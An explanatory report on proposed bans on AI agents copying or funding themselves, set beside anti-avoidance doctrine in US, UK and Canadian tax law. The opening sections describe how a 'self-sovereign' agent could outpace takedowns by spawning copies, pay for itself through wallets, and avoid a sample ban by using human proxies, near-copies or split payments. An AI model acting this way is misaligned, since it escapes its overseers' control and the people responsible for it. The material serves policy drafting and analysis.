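# Anti-avoidance rules in tax, money-laundering and firearms law as models for bans on AI agents that copy or fund themselves

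## The proposed bans on self-replication and self-funding, and the ways around them

An anti-avoidance rule targets people who reach a forbidden result through an act that the original law did not name. Such rules exist because most prohibitions and duties apply to one defined act. In the United States, a bank must report a cash transaction of more than $10,000, and a licensed gun dealer must run a check on the buyer. A customer who wants to avoid the report can split the cash into two smaller deposits, and a buyer who would fail the check can send a friend to buy the gun. Lawmakers in tax, money laundering, firearms and company ownership have dealt with such avoidance for decades, and their rules differ considerably between fields.

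A *targeted rule* is a rule that forbids or burdens one defined act. A *substitute route* is a different act, or a chain of acts, that produces the result the rule was meant to prevent. Lawyers also distinguish avoiding a rule, which means arranging one's affairs so that its words do not apply, from evading it, which means breaking the rule and hiding the breach. For example, a shopkeeper evades income tax by leaving cash sales out of the books, but avoids it, perhaps lawfully, by moving the shop into a company because companies pay a lower rate.

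Since 2024, scientists and campaigners have proposed targeted rules for AI systems. The best known would stop them from copying themselves, and a few people have also suggested keeping them away from money. Published accounts show no such ban in force, so drafters can still borrow techniques from tax, money-laundering and firearms law, if those techniques work on software.

### The two powers

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as browsing the web, writing and running code, and using other software services, often for long stretches with little supervision. Its deployer is the person or organisation that starts it and is legally responsible for it. *Self-replication* means that an agent causes another copy of itself to run. A stored copy of the model's files does not count until something runs it. *Self-funding* means that an agent obtains and controls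 money or credit that pays for its own operation, mainly rented computers and calls to the model.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an AI agent can both copy and fund itself. It describes a "self-sovereign agent" that keeps itself running without continuing human participation and has four properties. The agent performs tasks without a human watching in real time (operational independence). It acquires and spends enough money or computing credit to do without a fixed sponsor (resource autonomy). It can move or copy itself between computer systems, so that no single party can easily shut it down (persistence). It changes its methods when conditions change (adaptive capability).

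They set out four levels on the way there. A Level 1 agent uses tools, but a human sponsor supplies the accounts, the computers and the means of payment, and can end the agent by stopping the process or revoking its credentials. At Level 2 the agent holds and spends money, for instance through a cryptocurrency wallet, and meets a break-even condition:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

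E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over a day, a week or some other period. The right-hand side is its operating cost over the same period: model calls, outside tools, servers and storage, payment fees, and the waste from failed attempts. In their sketch, an agent earns $5 online from a job such as poster design and pays $0.75 in running costs. If each attempt costs $0.75 whether or not the poster sells, the agent breaks even when 15% of its posters sell.

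A Level 2 agent is still easy to stop, because it runs in one place and its host can switch it off whatever its balance. At Level 3 it rents further machines, transfers its keys and memory to them and starts copies, so that a whole lineage has to disappear before the agent does. The persistence condition compares two rates:

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

A lineage of agents grows when its copies come online faster than anyone removes them, for example when it starts four working copies a day and hosts remove three. Catching any one copy then changes little. A Level 4 agent can also rewrite its own strategies, tools and code when a platform bans it or it loses a source of income.

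The best reason for a single ban to cover both self-replication and self-funding is that an agent with both abilities is harder to stop than an agent with only one. A host can shut down an agent that has money but no copies, while an agent that has copies but no money still depends on whoever pays its bills.

It is uncertain how close existing agents are to Level 2, and Qu and colleagues changed their assessment within a month. In March 2026 they concluded from the benchmarks that agents could cover their costs on a range of tasks. In the April version they found only "limited evidence" of economic independence over long periods, and cited the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance jobs on which leading agents succeeded about 2.5% of the time. That result dates from 2025, so it is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

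Partial examples are already running. The *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024 whose agents hold their own wallets, issue crypto tokens to pay for their upkeep and breed successor agents. Qu and colleagues consider such systems fragile because most depend on a single source of income, typically the sale of joke cryptocurrencies. Some people want more such systems, and *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes agents that own assets and make binding agreements as "genuine economic peers to humans".

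### Who has proposed a ban, and in what words

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together Chinese and Western scientists. After a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, participants published a list of "red lines", limits that AI systems should never cross. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually known as the Beijing statement, no AI should be able to "copy or improve itself" without explicit human approval and help. This covers both exact copies and "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

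That addition is a small anti-avoidance rule. The drafters foresaw that a system could start something slightly different from itself and ruled that out in advance, though they gave no measure of "similar". The signatories asked for approval *and* assistance, so on a literal reading, an agent that had permission but did all the work alone would still cross the line. They also aimed to limit what a system is *able* to do, and wanted developers to prove beforehand that it would not cross the line. This red line does not mention money. A separate one, against actions that "unduly increase its power and influence", might cover an agent that accumulates funds, but it would be much harder to apply to an agent that only pays its server bill.

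The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly's session. It was organised by the French Center for AI Safety and the nonprofit The Future Society, and more than 300 prominent signatories asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. The campaign endorses no particular line. One of its examples is a prohibition on developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization", which the organisers credit to Chinese and US scientists. This example is looser than the Beijing text because it omits the requirement of human assistance and the clause about similar systems. An agent that starts a near-copy would breach the Beijing wording but might well not breach this one.

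In March 2025, Stuart Russell and eight other members of a council on AI had already set out a version with no exception for approval. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, they wrote that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves", and listed this among behaviours that stay forbidden even when they would serve a human request. It is unclear how this fits with "autonomously", since a copy made on request is arguably not made autonomously. They stressed that listing a red line did not mean they advocated making it law.

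In March 2026 a coalition of faith groups, labour unions, conservative media voices and progressive organisations (described in Hardin, 2026, *Statement of Shared Principles on AI*) demanded that AI systems "must not be designed so that they can self-replicate". This demand, made in the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, puts the duty on designers. In a poll that the campaign published alongside the declaration, 76% of US voters agreed. But the pollsters combined self-replication with self-improvement, resistance to shutdown and control of weapons of mass destruction, so the figure gives little idea of what voters think about copying alone.

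None of these proposals names self-funding. The nearest thing to a ban on it came up in December 2025 at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and law that met that year in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records a closed session there with 76 experts, some of whom discussed prohibiting advanced models from using "large financial or cloud compute services", so that a model could not gather resources for its own aims. The idea drew support in the discussion groups but did not reach consensus. It is wider than a ban on self-funding because it would apply whatever the money was for, but narrower because it might miss a small wallet. Participants also noticed that a model could get around the prohibition by persuading or instructing human proxies to acquire the resources.

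Some US state legislators have proposed barring AI systems from owning property, though their aim is to deny AI legal personhood. Under one Missouri bill, as summarised by the state's House of Representatives, an AI system could not be recognised as an "owner, controller, or holder of title" of any property, including financial accounts. *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* (Didonna, 2026) reports on a Missouri Senate bill that would extend the bar on title to digital assets, and AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* describes similar bills in Ohio and Wisconsin. Such a law would settle who owns a wallet but might not stop an agent from using one. Qu and colleagues point out that whoever has the cryptographic keys controls the cryptocurrency, without needing an account in a verified person's name. An agent with the keys can therefore pay for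 its servers even if the law does not recognise it as the owner.

### The position in late 2026

As far as published accounts show, no government had a ban on self-replication or self-funding in force at the start of December 2026. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted laws against AI personhood. AI Frontiers counts Tennessee as a fourth, although The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) listed Tennessee's bill as still pending in June. These laws concern legal status and do not regulate copying or spending. The Global Call's organisers keep a list of existing red lines, which includes binding law such as the EU AI Act, but its only entry on replication is the non-binding Beijing statement.

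Officials have meanwhile focused on other measures. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). That same week the Global Call's organisers joined AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which prioritises limits on recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself) and asks governments to open negotiations. Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would also ban self-improving models until federal safeguards exist. Its main provisions, as listed in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), include controls to stop models escaping from laboratories, but none specifically covers agents that copy or fund themselves. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence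 Act was still a bill on 19 November, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026). Five days later, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported a timetable that leaves little hope of meeting the Global Call's deadline at the end of December.

### A sample ban and four test cases

Since no legislature has supplied a text to examine, an invented one has to serve:

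> An AI agent must not (1) start another copy of itself, or (2) control money that pays for its own operation, unless a named person has approved that act. Spending under $500 a week needs no approval.

The sample forbids acts, whereas the Beijing signatories wanted to rule out abilities. It exempts approved acts, because companies have ordinary reasons to let an agent start copies or buy computing time, and it also allows small sums. That allowance could keep two agents running around the clock. Qu and colleagues cite a reported running cost of roughly one dollar an hour for agents on MiniMax M2.5, a cheap language model. At that price, one agent costs $168 a week, and three would cost $504, which is over the limit.

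An agent cannot go to prison, and it can be made to pay a fine only if somebody can seize its money, so the deployer is liable for a breach. Qu and colleagues doubt that liability would deter everyone, because it depends on the authorities finding an owner. Some deployers will be anonymous from the start, and a self-sovereign agent may keep running after its owner has lost interest or lost control. They would add powers to freeze an agent's funds, continuing liability for people who enable or profit from it, and monitoring for unusual patterns of automated server rental. They are mainly worried about evasion, which better wording does little to prevent. Wording matters more for avoidance, and in each of the following cases somebody could argue that the sample ban's words do not apply.

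1. A person starts the copy because the agent asked. The agent prepares the files and instructions, and an employee or a hired stranger carries them out. Qu and colleagues mention a platform, RentaHuman, through which agents can already hire people for physical tasks.

2. The agent starts a similar system, not an exact copy. The new system might have the same memory, goals and tools but run on another company's model, or on a slightly retrained version of the agent's own.

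3. The agent splits its spending into amounts under the threshold. Operating costs of $1,500 a week could go out through four wallets at $375 each, or through several agents that each pay part of the bill.

4. A person or company holds money that the agent directs. The account is in the name of the deployer, an acquaintance or a company with no other business, and the holder pays whatever the agent says to pay. A milder form may become common. Qu and colleagues expect early developers to prefer a wallet that they share with their agents, or a second wallet into which each agent pays part of its surplus, because both arrangements let the developer take a profit.

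## Substance over form in tax law

Tax disputes often depend on similar arguments about words, although taxpayers usually want to qualify for an exemption or deduction rather than avoid a prohibition. Their arrangement fits the statute's words but produces a result that the legislature probably never meant to allow. American courts respond by putting *substance over form*, judging the arrangement by what it does rather than by its legal label or separate steps.

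### Gregory v. Helvering

The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory owned all the shares of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. In 1928 the Monitor shares could be sold at a large profit. If United had sold them, it would have owed tax on the gain, and Gregory would have owed more tax when United paid her the money as a dividend.

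Instead, Gregory had a new company, the Averill Corporation, set up in Delaware on 18 September. Three days later United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all of its shares to her. On 24 September she dissolved Averill and received its only asset, the Monitor shares. She sold them immediately for $133,333.33, subtracted a cost of $57,325.45 and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88.

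Under the Revenue Act of 1928, shareholders owed no tax on stock received "in pursuance of a plan of reorganization". A company's transfer of part of its assets to a second company counted as a reorganisation if the first company or its shareholders controlled the second immediately afterwards. United had transferred part of its assets to Averill, and Gregory, United's only shareholder, controlled Averill immediately afterwards. She had also kept all her United shares, as the exemption required. She therefore owed nothing on receiving the Averill shares, and when she dissolved Averill she owed tax only on her gain.

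The Commissioner of Internal Revenue ignored Averill and taxed Gregory as if United had paid her the sale proceeds as a dividend. The Board of Tax Appeals heard the case first and sided with Gregory. It reasoned that Averill and the transfers were real, so their purpose was irrelevant, and that a very detailed statute leaves judges little room to read anything into it.

On appeal in *Helvering v. Gregory*, Judge Learned Hand (1934) accepted much of this. He agreed that anyone may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as possible, and that a taxpayer does not lose an exemption by wanting to avoid tax. But he reasoned that a sentence can mean more than its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes". Congress had exempted reorganisations so that companies could rearrange their businesses, and Averill had no business to rearrange. Hand also thought the Commissioner was wrong to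 treat the steps as if they had never happened, since Averill had existed and had owned the shares. The steps did not have to be undone, but they were not what Congress meant by a reorganisation, so Gregory owed the tax.

The Supreme Court agreed. It asked whether what Gregory did, leaving her tax motive aside, "was the thing which the statute intended". It found that she had received shares through a company, Averill, that did nothing else and lasted six days. The Court did fault the plan for having no business purpose, but it inferred this from Averill's activities rather than Gregory's state of mind.

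### Treating linked steps as one

Gregory's argument depended on taking each step separately. Under the *step transaction doctrine*, a court can merge steps that belong together and tax the result as a single transaction. *Patel v. Commissioner* (Jones, 2025), a US Tax Court opinion, describes an early example, the 1945 case *Commissioner v. Court Holding Co.* A corporation had negotiated the sale of an asset but would have owed a large tax on it. It transferred the asset to its two shareholders as a dividend, and they sold it to the same buyer. The Supreme Court treated the corporation as the seller.

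Courts have used three tests to decide whether to treat a series of steps as a single transaction. The strictest is met if the taxpayer, on taking the first step, was already legally bound to take the later one. Another is met if the early steps would have been pointless without the later ones. The broadest is met if the taxpayer intended from the start to reach the final result through the whole series. A taxpayer who plans a second step but stays free to abandon it may meet the broadest test without meeting the strictest.

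A court uses this doctrine to decide what happened for tax purposes. It may then have to decide, under the *economic substance doctrine*, whether what happened had any effect or purpose apart from saving tax.

### The test in section 7701(o)

Judges developed the economic substance doctrine from *Gregory* onwards, but they disagreed about its content. Some appeals courts required a transaction to have both a real economic effect and a business purpose, while others accepted either or weighed a range of factors. In 2010 Congress wrote the stricter version into section 7701(o) of the tax code. A transaction now has economic substance only if both of these hold, leaving federal income tax effects aside:

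- the transaction changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way;
- the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for entering into it.

Suppose a company pays $1 million in fees to move money in a circle among its own subsidiaries and saves $5 million in tax. Apart from the tax saving, the transaction only leaves the company $1 million poorer, and the company had no other reason to do it, so it fails both parts of the test. Moving a factory closer to customers would normally pass both, even if the company also pays less tax there.

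Congress limited the test to transactions to which the economic substance doctrine "is relevant", and told courts to decide relevance as if the new section had never been enacted. Courts before 2010 had not used that word, so judges have to look for a standard of relevance that nobody had stated.

A taxpayer whose transaction fails the economic substance test owes the tax plus a penalty of 20% of the underpaid amount, or 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the transaction. Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025) notes that the taxpayer must make this disclosure with the return, not later. Liability is also strict. *Tax Court Addresses Economic Substance and Disclosure Penalties in Micro-Captive Case* (2025) explains that the taxpayer's intent makes no difference once the transaction has failed.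 On $1 million of underpaid tax, a taxpayer who took careful advice and honestly believed the plan was lawful still owes another $200,000 or $400,000, depending on disclosure.

### Liberty Global's four steps

The most prominent recent dispute over relevance is *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America*, which the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, decided on 21 April 2026. Liberty Global, Inc. is an American telecommunications company that had a British parent. In 2018 it held, through other companies, 56.6% of a Belgian holding company whose subsidiary, Telenet Group, ran a telecoms business. It stood to make a taxable gain of $2.4 billion from selling that stake.

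Its advisers found a gap in the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017. A US company that sold a foreign subsidiary could treat its gain as a dividend, up to the amount of the subsidiary's accumulated earnings, and then deduct the dividend. Normally the company would already have paid tax on earnings like those at issue here, but that tax applied only if the subsidiary still had a US shareholder on the last day of its tax year. If the subsidiary changed hands a few days earlier, its earnings could escape the tax and still support the deduction.

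Liberty Global therefore needed the Belgian holding company to have large earnings, and to sell it before New Year. The plan, code-named Project Soy, had four steps:

1. On 26 December 2018 Telenet Group reduced the recorded value of its shares by $4.6 billion, which gave the holding company a claim against it for money.
2. The holding company took over a financing company from Telenet Group for $4. For US tax purposes, the financing company's loans to Telenet Group now belonged to the holding company.
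3. Telenet Group replaced some of its ordinary shares with debt and preferred shares, and converted to a type of Belgian company that US tax law always classes as a corporation. Until then it had counted as a mere division of the holding company. The conversion counted as an exchange between two separate companies, on which the holding company made a huge gain.
4. Liberty Global's affiliate sold its stake in the holding company to the British parent for a $3.2 billion note, a promise to pay from one group company to another.

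The first three steps created about $4.8 billion of earnings for tax purposes. This let Liberty Global treat its $2.4 billion gain in the fourth step as a dividend and cancel it with a $2.4 billion deduction.

The Treasury issued a regulation in 2019 to close the gap retroactively. Liberty Global complied at first, then filed an amended return and sued for a refund of almost $110 million. A district court held the regulation invalid because the Treasury had skipped the required public notice and comment. Without that targeted rule, the government relied on the economic substance doctrine and won.

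### Why the majority judged the whole plan

On appeal, Liberty Global argued that it had complied with every relevant provision and that courts cannot use the doctrine to override the tax code. Two of the three judges rejected this argument. Writing for the majority, Judge Michael Murphy held that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the code mechanically to obtain a benefit that Congress did not intend. The taxpayer in *Gregory* had also complied with the letter of the law, and Congress codified the doctrine partly because a 2004 ruling had questioned whether judges could use it against a compliant taxpayer. Murphy's approach is close to a statutory general anti-avoidance rule, such as the one Canada's Supreme Court applied in *Deans Knight* (2023).

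Liberty Global also argued that its plan consisted of basic business transactions, such as forming a corporation and choosing how to finance it, which a congressional committee had said fell outside the doctrine. Murphy replied that the court had to judge the plan as a whole. Section 7701(o) defines a transaction to include a series of transactions. The plan's four steps took four days, and Liberty Global admitted that it would probably not have taken the first three without the sale. Advisers would add an ordinary step to every plan if that were enough to protect it.

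This last argument is hard to answer, but the case was easier than most. Liberty Global had conceded that the first three steps failed both parts of the test, and it did not challenge the district court's account of what Congress intended. If a company contested either point, a court would have much more to decide. Alston & Bird (2026) warn that the decision makes it riskier to rely on detailed provisions as written, and Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit Affirms District Court Economic Substance Doctrine* criticizes the decision for giving little guidance. Both law firms have clients who want predictable rules. *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026), a post on a tax-procedure blog, approves of the result and calls the steps "farcical".

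### Rules of pure form

Judge Allison Eid dissented. She would apply the doctrine only where the provision behind the tax benefit depends on economic reality or the taxpayer's motive. The deduction for a "loss" is one example, because a judge can ask whether the taxpayer is actually poorer. The deduction for interest on a debt is another. In *Knetsch v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court denied an interest deduction because the loans were a façade and gave the taxpayer nothing except the deduction.

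Eid argued that other provisions are "all form and no substance", a phrase she took from an earlier appeals decision. Her main example is the entity-classification election. The owner of many kinds of business can tick a box on a form to choose whether the business counts as a separate corporation for tax purposes. The business itself does not change, and the owner needs no commercial reason. A judge cannot usefully ask whether such a business is really a corporation for tax purposes, because the election makes it one. Telenet Group changed its legal form under Belgian law instead of ticking a box, but Eid put its conversion in the same category because the same regulations governed it.

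Eid made much the same point about timing. In *Cottage Savings* (1991), the Supreme Court let a taxpayer deduct real losses even though it had timed a sale to produce them and its economic position had barely changed. Liberty Global likewise chose when to sell a company that had really gained value. The government accepted that it would have taxed the created earnings if Liberty Global had waited until the last day of the year to sell. Eid did not see how earnings that were real on 31 December could be artificial on 28 December.

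That is her best point, and Murphy does not answer it directly. He implies that Congress meant the tax and the deduction to work together, so a taxpayer could not take the deduction on earnings that had escaped the tax. Whether that is enough depends on how much weight a court may give to Congress's purpose when the statute's text supports the opposite result.

The judges agreed that some tax rules depend only on a transaction's form. Murphy accepted that Congress can reward transactions with no economic content, citing a special type of export company that Congress designed for that purpose. But he wanted evidence that Congress had meant to do so, while Eid wanted evidence in the provision's own words that economic reality mattered. They also divided the plan differently, because Murphy's question about what Congress intended allowed him to look at the plan as a whole, while Eid's question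 about what each provision requires meant going through it step by step.

### Patel v. Commissioner

The Tax Court had taken a different view of relevance five months earlier, in *Patel*. Sunil Patel, an eye surgeon in Texas, set up two small insurance companies to insure his own businesses. The businesses deducted the premiums, and insurers that small could elect favourable tax treatment of their premium income if the premiums stayed below a limit, initially $1.2 million a year. From 2013 to 2016 the businesses paid these insurers just over $4.5 million, while also paying $68,000 to $106,000 a year for commercial policies against many of the same risks. Patel's assistant once emailed to ask for "the max" they could pay in. Much of the money went through a reinsurance pool and came back within a year.

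The Tax Court had already ruled in 2024 that this was not insurance, so only the penalties remained. Jones, joined by all the other judges who took part, held that relevance is a separate question from the two-part test, since otherwise the word "relevant" would add nothing to the statute. She expressly disagreed with the district court in *Liberty Global*, which had treated them as one question. To decide relevance, she looked at past cases and found that judges had often applied the doctrine to insurance, including insurance from a company's own subsidiary. The Patels then failed the two-part test, and she upheld the 40% penalty rate for 2014 and 2015. But she gave no general test of relevance, as Mondaq's *Economic Substance Back on the Docket* points out.

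American judges have therefore proposed three ways to decide relevance. Murphy looks to what Congress intended, Eid looks to the words of the particular provision, and Jones looks to earlier cases of the same kind. The Patels would probably have lost under any of them, because whether a payment buys insurance depends on real-world facts. The choice matters much more for tax elections and other formal rules, where Murphy would allow a challenge that Eid would not.

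The disagreement has continued since April. Business groups backed Liberty Global's request for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gave the tax authority a "blank check", according to Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global*. On 17 August the full court refused the request in an order also titled *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026). Three of its twelve judges voted to rehear the case, and Eid cited *Patel* in support. Liberty Global's remaining option was to petition the Supreme Court by mid-November, unless the Court allowed more time. *Patel* is already influencing the Tax Court. Bloomberg Law's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026) reports a second 40% penalty, in May, against the owner of a metal-coating business. An appeal by the Patels would normally go to the Fifth Circuit, which does not have to follow the Tenth. Steptoe's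 *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic Substance Doctrine* suggests that taxpayers in other circuits could base their arguments on Eid's dissent.

### The conditions for judging by substance

A court can judge an arrangement by its substance only if the rule refers to real-world facts that a judge can compare with the arrangement. A judge can find out whether a company reorganised its business or whether a taxpayer lost money, but if the rule requires only a ticked box, there is nothing further to check. Murphy's approach relaxes this condition by comparing the plan with the purpose of the legislation, but the court must then be able to identify that purpose with some confidence. In Liberty Global, the court did not have to resolve a dispute about purpose.

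The authorities must also be able to see the steps together. In all three cases a taxpayer had to claim a benefit on a tax return, so the authorities could start with that person or group and trace the steps back. Gregory did not dispute that her steps formed one plan, Liberty Global had drawn its own chart of the steps, and in *Patel* the court had years of emails.

Finally, the outcome of a case can depend on how the transaction is defined. Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026) stresses how carefully companies now need to define their transactions. On its own, Telenet Group's conversion was an ordinary change of company form, but with the other three steps it helped shelter $2.4 billion from tax. The court could easily treat the four steps as one transaction because they took four days and Liberty Global admitted they were connected. That would have been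 harder if the steps had taken three years and some had served a commercial purpose.

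## General anti-avoidance rules

Canada and the United Kingdom have each enacted a *general anti-avoidance rule* (GAAR), which goes further than the American economic substance doctrine. A GAAR cancels tax advantages from arrangements that comply with the wording of tax law but abuse its purpose.

Canada's Parliament passed its general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) in 1988 because targeted rules kept failing. When Parliament closed a loophole with a more complicated rule, tax advisers would find loopholes in that rule. In 1985–86, corporate tax revenue was C$1.2 billion below the first forecast. As the Supreme Court of Canada recounted in *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023), people at the time blamed this largely on companies that used past losses in unexpected ways.

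A general anti-avoidance rule normally applies to an arrangement that meets three conditions: it produces a tax advantage, obtaining that advantage is one of its purposes, and it abuses the aim of the tax provisions involved. Many ordinary decisions meet the first two conditions, so most disputes are about the third. For example, a saver who opens a tax-free account does so to pay less tax, but this isn't abuse because the legislature wanted savers to use the account that way.

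### The UK test

The UK's version, officially called the general anti-abuse rule, applies to arrangements made since 17 July 2013. Section 207 of the Finance Act 2013 covers an arrangement if it would be reasonable to conclude, from all the circumstances, that obtaining a tax advantage was one of its main purposes. This is a purpose test, meaning that it depends on why somebody did something. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, can meet it using outward facts, without proving what the taxpayer was thinking.

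Such an arrangement is abusive only if it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the tax rules it uses. Under the Act, a court must consider whether the results fit the principles and policy behind those rules, whether the taxpayer used contrived or abnormal steps, and whether the arrangement was meant to exploit a shortcoming in the rules. A deduction much larger than the taxpayer's real loss can indicate abuse if Parliament probably did not anticipate it. If the arrangement followed established practice that HMRC had accepted, that can indicate that it is not abusive.

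Because section 207 uses "reasonable" twice, a judge who finds a scheme unreasonable cannot rule against the taxpayer on that basis alone, as they could under a plain test of reasonableness. The judge must also ask whether a sensible person could hold the opposite view. If so, the taxpayer wins. HMRC's *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020) describes this as a high threshold, which gives the taxpayer the benefit of any reasonable doubt.

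Graham Aaronson, the barrister who led the study behind the rule, proposed slightly different wording in 2011, which would have exempted any arrangement that "can reasonably be regarded as a reasonable exercise of choices" offered by the tax Acts. The government's draft of June 2012 left out the reference to choices, and Clifford Chance's *The draft GAAR the double reasonableness test* (2012) warned that the rule might become more intrusive than the original proposal. The final Act did not restore Aaronson's wording, but it added a reference to the relevant tax provisions.

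HMRC must prove that an arrangement is abusive. Before it makes a final decision to apply the GAAR, it must also ask the GAAR Advisory Panel, a committee of independent tax specialists, whether the arrangement was a reasonable course of action. Three panel members consider each case. According to HMRC's *Information about the general anti-abuse rule*, no HMRC staff sit on the panel, and if members disagree, the panel reports all their opinions. These opinions do not bind HMRC or the courts, but a court must take them into account.

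### Deans Knight and the benefits of control

Canadian courts apply the country's general anti-avoidance rule without a double reasonableness test, asking whether a transaction frustrates the "object, spirit and purpose" of a provision. *Deans Knight* is the leading recent example.

Canadian companies can carry a business loss forward for up to 20 years and deduct it from later profits. Without a limit, a profitable business could buy a failed company just to deduct its losses. Section 111(5) of the Income Tax Act therefore cancels old losses when a person or group acquires control of a company, unless the company continues the same or a similar business. Control here means legal control, normally enough voting shares to elect a majority of the board.

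In 2007 Forbes Medi-Tech, a struggling drug-research and food-additive company, had about C$90 million in unused losses, research spending and tax credits. It was unlikely ever to earn enough profit to use them. Its chief financial officer told the board that another company might pay 4 to 4.5 cents on the dollar for them, or at most C$4 million.

The company that paid was Matco, a venture capital firm. Forbes first became a subsidiary of a new company, Newco, which took over its assets and debts, leaving Forbes a shell with tax deductions. In 2008 Matco paid nearly C$3 million for a debenture, a loan that it could convert into 35% of the shell's voting shares and all of its non-voting shares, which together made up 79% of the equity. Newco kept the other 65% of the voting shares, and Matco guaranteed it at least C$800,000 for them. Newco did not have to sell, and would generally receive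 the money even if it had no opportunity to do so.

Newco's majority gave it little power. Without Matco's consent, the shell could not issue shares, pay dividends, sign contracts or do anything except consider the new business that Matco had a year to find. Newco could reject that business but would then lose the C$800,000. Matco's managing director also bought 100 shares through a holding company that did not sign the agreement. An agreement signed by every shareholder could have counted in deciding who had legal control.

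Matco found a fund manager, Deans Knight Capital Management, that wanted to raise money from the public to buy corporate debt at the low prices of the financial crisis. The manager used the shell instead of forming a new company. The shell took the name Deans Knight Income Corporation, raised just over C$100 million in March 2009, and deducted nearly C$65 million of its old losses and other tax attributes over four years. Matco bought Newco's remaining shares in April, after the public offering had diluted them.

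Everyone agreed before the Supreme Court that nobody had acquired legal control, so section 111(5) did not apply. The company also accepted that it had obtained a tax benefit through transactions designed for that purpose. The only remaining issue was whether the transactions were abusive, which the government had to prove. The Tax Court had found no abuse, but the Federal Court of Appeal had disagreed.

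The Supreme Court ruled for the government by seven to one. Writing for the majority, Justice Malcolm Rowe separated Parliament's reason for enacting section 111(5) from the way the section works. Parliament wanted to stop unrelated parties from taking over a company and using its losses to shelter a different business for new shareholders. Legal control was a convenient marker for such takeovers, but it did not explain what was wrong with them. Rowe then compared Parliament's aim with the resulting company, which had new assets, new shareholders and a new business, and was connected with Forbes only by its tax deductions.

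Rowe held that Matco had obtained the *functional equivalent* of control, meaning that it achieved the result Parliament wanted to prevent without acquiring the legal right that section 111(5) names. He considered what a controlling shareholder normally gets. The agreement gave Matco a say in who sat on the board and restricted what the directors could do. Newco could vote, receive dividends and claim the company's remaining property on dissolution, but it needed Matco's consent for almost any use of those rights. Newco's freedom to refuse Matco's proposal was illusory, since the shell could do nothing else and Newco badly needed the money.

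Justice Suzanne Côté dissented, arguing that Parliament had deliberately chosen legal control as the test. In 1988 it had introduced a broader test, based on influence in fact, for other parts of the Act but not for section 111(5). If Parliament leaves a highly foreseeable gap in a targeted rule, she argued, the gap is probably intentional, and taxpayers may use it. She also thought that a contract could never be equivalent to a company's constitution, because the law enforces the two differently. Functional equivalence, in her view, had "no known boundaries". The Tax Court had heard the witnesses and believed that Newco was free to keep its shares.

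Rowe explained convincingly why Parliament chose a narrow test of control for companies in general. A broad test would have cancelled losses in many ordinary deals. A broader inquiry does less harm under the GAAR, because a court applies the GAAR only after finding that tax was the main reason for a transaction. Rowe accepted that some arrangements short of legal control would not be abusive, but he did not explain how close to control an investor could safely come.

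Later cases have involved facts similar to those in *Deans Knight*. In *MMV Capital Partners*, also decided in 2023, an investor had acquired over 99% of the equity in a company whose only asset was its tax losses, but had stopped just short of legal control. The Federal Court of Appeal applied the GAAR. Steve Suarez points out in *GAAR Two Years Later* (2024) that the courts still ask about control, whereas the government had argued for applying the limits on losses after any fundamental change in share ownership. Côté's fear of an unlimited concept had therefore not come true by early 2024.

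### Gaps that a general rule cannot fill

A British case raised much the same question as Côté's dissent. When a company with few owners lends money to one of them, it owes tax if the loan is still unpaid nine months after its financial year ends. Otherwise owners could take profits out as loans and never pay tax on a dividend. Pinsent Masons' *GAAR advisory panel backs UK taxpayer in anti-abuse dispute for first time* describes a company, Z, that lent £10.8 million to M, its majority shareholder and a director. Shortly before the tax fell due, M repaid Z with new loans from Y, a subsidiary of Z. The rules Parliament passed in 2013 against recycling such loans did not address money from another company in the same group.

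The GAAR Advisory Panel (2022) decided this was a reasonable course of action. Its opinion is dated 26 April 2022, and the government published it on 21 July. HMRC had made nearly two dozen referrals by that August, and BKL's *Participator loans* (2022) notes that the panel had agreed with HMRC every time before this one.

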